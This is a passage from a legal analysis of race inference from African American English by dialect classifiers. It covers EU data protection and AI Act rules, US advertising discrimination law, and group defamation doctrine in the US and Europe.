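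If a platform stores "likely Black" next to a username, that label almost certainly falls under Article 9, even if it is wrong. Whether Article 9 covers a bare dialect score is less clear. The court has not ruled on one, and if every weak clue counted, a user's taste in music would be special-category data too. The outcome would probably depend on whether the platform links the score to a person and how it uses the score.

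Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". That exception may not cover race inferred from public posts, because someone who posts in AAE hasn't obviously made their race public.

Most people who write AAE live in the United States, so the GDPR often won't apply to them. It does apply to a Black American living in Berlin, and to processing by a company's European offices, wherever its users live.

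### Why the biometric ban probably misses typed text

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

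A dialect classifier works on the words of a text, and the same words would get the same score whoever typed them. The European Commission drew a similar line in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, treating the way a person types as biometric but not the content of the text. One could still argue that the classifier processes a behavioural characteristic, because writing is a kind of behaviour and an unusual style can identify its author.

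The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a program that infers race from typed posts, though no court has ruled on this. A program that inferred race from a recording of the same person's voice would be much more likely to violate it. The distinction is odd, because the harm to someone on a list of Black users is the same whether the list came from voices or tweets. The GDPR is the main protection for text.

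### Race data for finding bias

A strict ban on race data could stop a company from finding out that its software discriminates. The AI Act originally addressed this only for providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some hiring tools. The July 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems and those that provide or use other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on July 27.

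Article 4a lets these companies "exceptionally" process special-category data to detect and correct bias, as long as the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The company uses strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names, and restricts and records access.
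- It doesn't let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier.
- It keeps a record of why it needed the data.

The article doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for narrow limits in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

The condition on other data is a serious obstacle to inferring race from dialect. Race data isn't strictly necessary for finding a bias against AAE, since comparing paired texts can reveal it. A platform that wants to know whether its filter harms Black users has a much stronger case for needing race data, but it would have to explain why it guessed race from dialect instead of asking a sample of users their race.

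The ban on sharing also makes Article 4a poorly suited to outside audits. A platform can't simply hand its race labels to a university, although it could publish the totals. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### One score, two uses

Suppose a platform scores every post for African American English (AAE). One team uses the scores to check whether the moderation filter removes too many harmless posts. Another sells advertisers access to users who often write in AAE.

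In the United States, the audit raises few problems under discrimination law. The credit and housing statutes don't cover the removal of posts, and the audit resembles what the CFPB did with borrowers. The platform should still check state privacy laws, since some, such as California's, treat racial origin as sensitive information. X's developer terms might stop an outside researcher from doing the same audit.

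In the EU, an audit team is safest if it removes usernames, scores the posts and reports the results by dialect. If it instead links the scores to accounts and describes the high scorers as Black users, it probably needs an exception to Article 9. Article 4a could provide one, but only if the team can show that nothing less intrusive would work.

In the United States, the legality of the advertising audience depends largely on what the advertiser is selling. Using it to advertise apartments is very risky, even though the platform could point out that it selected people for their dialect and that some of them are white. The Justice Department challenged Meta's lookalike tool, which selected people by resemblance, and an audience of AAE writers would seem to "relate to" race in the sense of Meta's settlement. Although that settlement binds only Meta, the Fair Housing Act applies to everyone.

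Intent matters more for loans. If the platform builds the audience so that a lender can avoid Black customers, that is disparate treatment, which remains illegal. If an algorithm by itself stops showing loan offers to AAE writers because they rarely click on them, the claim would be one of disparate impact, which the CFPB no longer recognises for credit. The 2026 rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. An advertisement for running shoes falls outside both statutes.

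EU law depends less on what is being advertised. The platform can't rely on Article 4a, because selling advertisements isn't bias detection. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, even if the user consents. The platform would have to convince a regulator that its AAE score doesn't reveal race, which would be hard if its sales staff had described the audience as Black.

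### Defaming a group

Garg and colleagues worried that impostors writing in AAE could defame Black people as a group. US defamation law offers almost no remedy for that. A person can sue only over a false statement that is "of and concerning" them, and a statement about a large group isn't about any particular member.

A federal judge in Illinois applied this rule in *Stang v. Union for Reform Judaism*. *Statements about American Jews as a Group Can't Be Libelous*, a post on law professor Eugene Volokh's blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses the case. The plaintiffs objected to a newspaper article that argued white Jews had benefited from racism. The judge found that the article couldn't reasonably be read as referring to them individually. Illinois law allows an exception when a group is so small that readers would apply the words to each member.

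Casebriefs' *Neiman Marcus v. Lait* gives an idea of how small a group must be for its members to sue for defamation. Employees of the department store Neiman Marcus sued over a book that insulted the staff. The court let the claim by 15 of the store's 25 salesmen continue, but rejected the claim by 30 of its 382 saleswomen because that group was too large. The CFPB's tables count 27 million Black adults, so a researcher who mistook trolls for Black users and published a false rate of abuse would be safe from a defamation suit by Black users as a group.

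The Supreme Court upheld a criminal law against group libel in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). By a 5–4 vote, it affirmed the conviction of Joseph Beauharnais, the president of the White Circle League, for circulating a pamphlet that associated Black people with rape, robbery and marijuana. The court has never formally overruled the decision. But it has since extended free-speech protection to much defamatory speech, beginning with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Beauharnais* concludes that the ruling "may retain little if any force".

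An individual has better prospects than a group. A woman whose photograph appears on a fake account can argue that readers will think she wrote the posts, because the account identifies her. The account also makes other Black women look ridiculous, but they have no such claim because it doesn't identify them.

Some European countries protect groups from defamation, mostly through criminal law. France's press law of 1881, as amended, punishes public defamation of a group because of its origin, ethnicity, race or religion with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Established anti-racism organisations can take part in the case, so no individual has to show that the words were about them. Section 130 of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to attack the human dignity of a racial group by insulting or maliciously defaming it in a way that could disturb the public peace.

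English civil law is closer to American law. In *Knupffer v London Express Newspaper* (1944), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a leading member of a Russian émigré party because the article was about the party, not him. But England has a separate crime of stirring up racial hatred.

Even the French law would be hard to apply to the fake accounts. It defines defamation as attributing to someone a fact that damages their honour, and a post claiming that Black people live off fraud would qualify. Someone who poses online as one foolish Black woman makes no claim about Black people as a group, but leaves readers to generalize. A prosecutor would also have to identify the author, which is difficult when the posts come from an anonymous 4chan user in another country.
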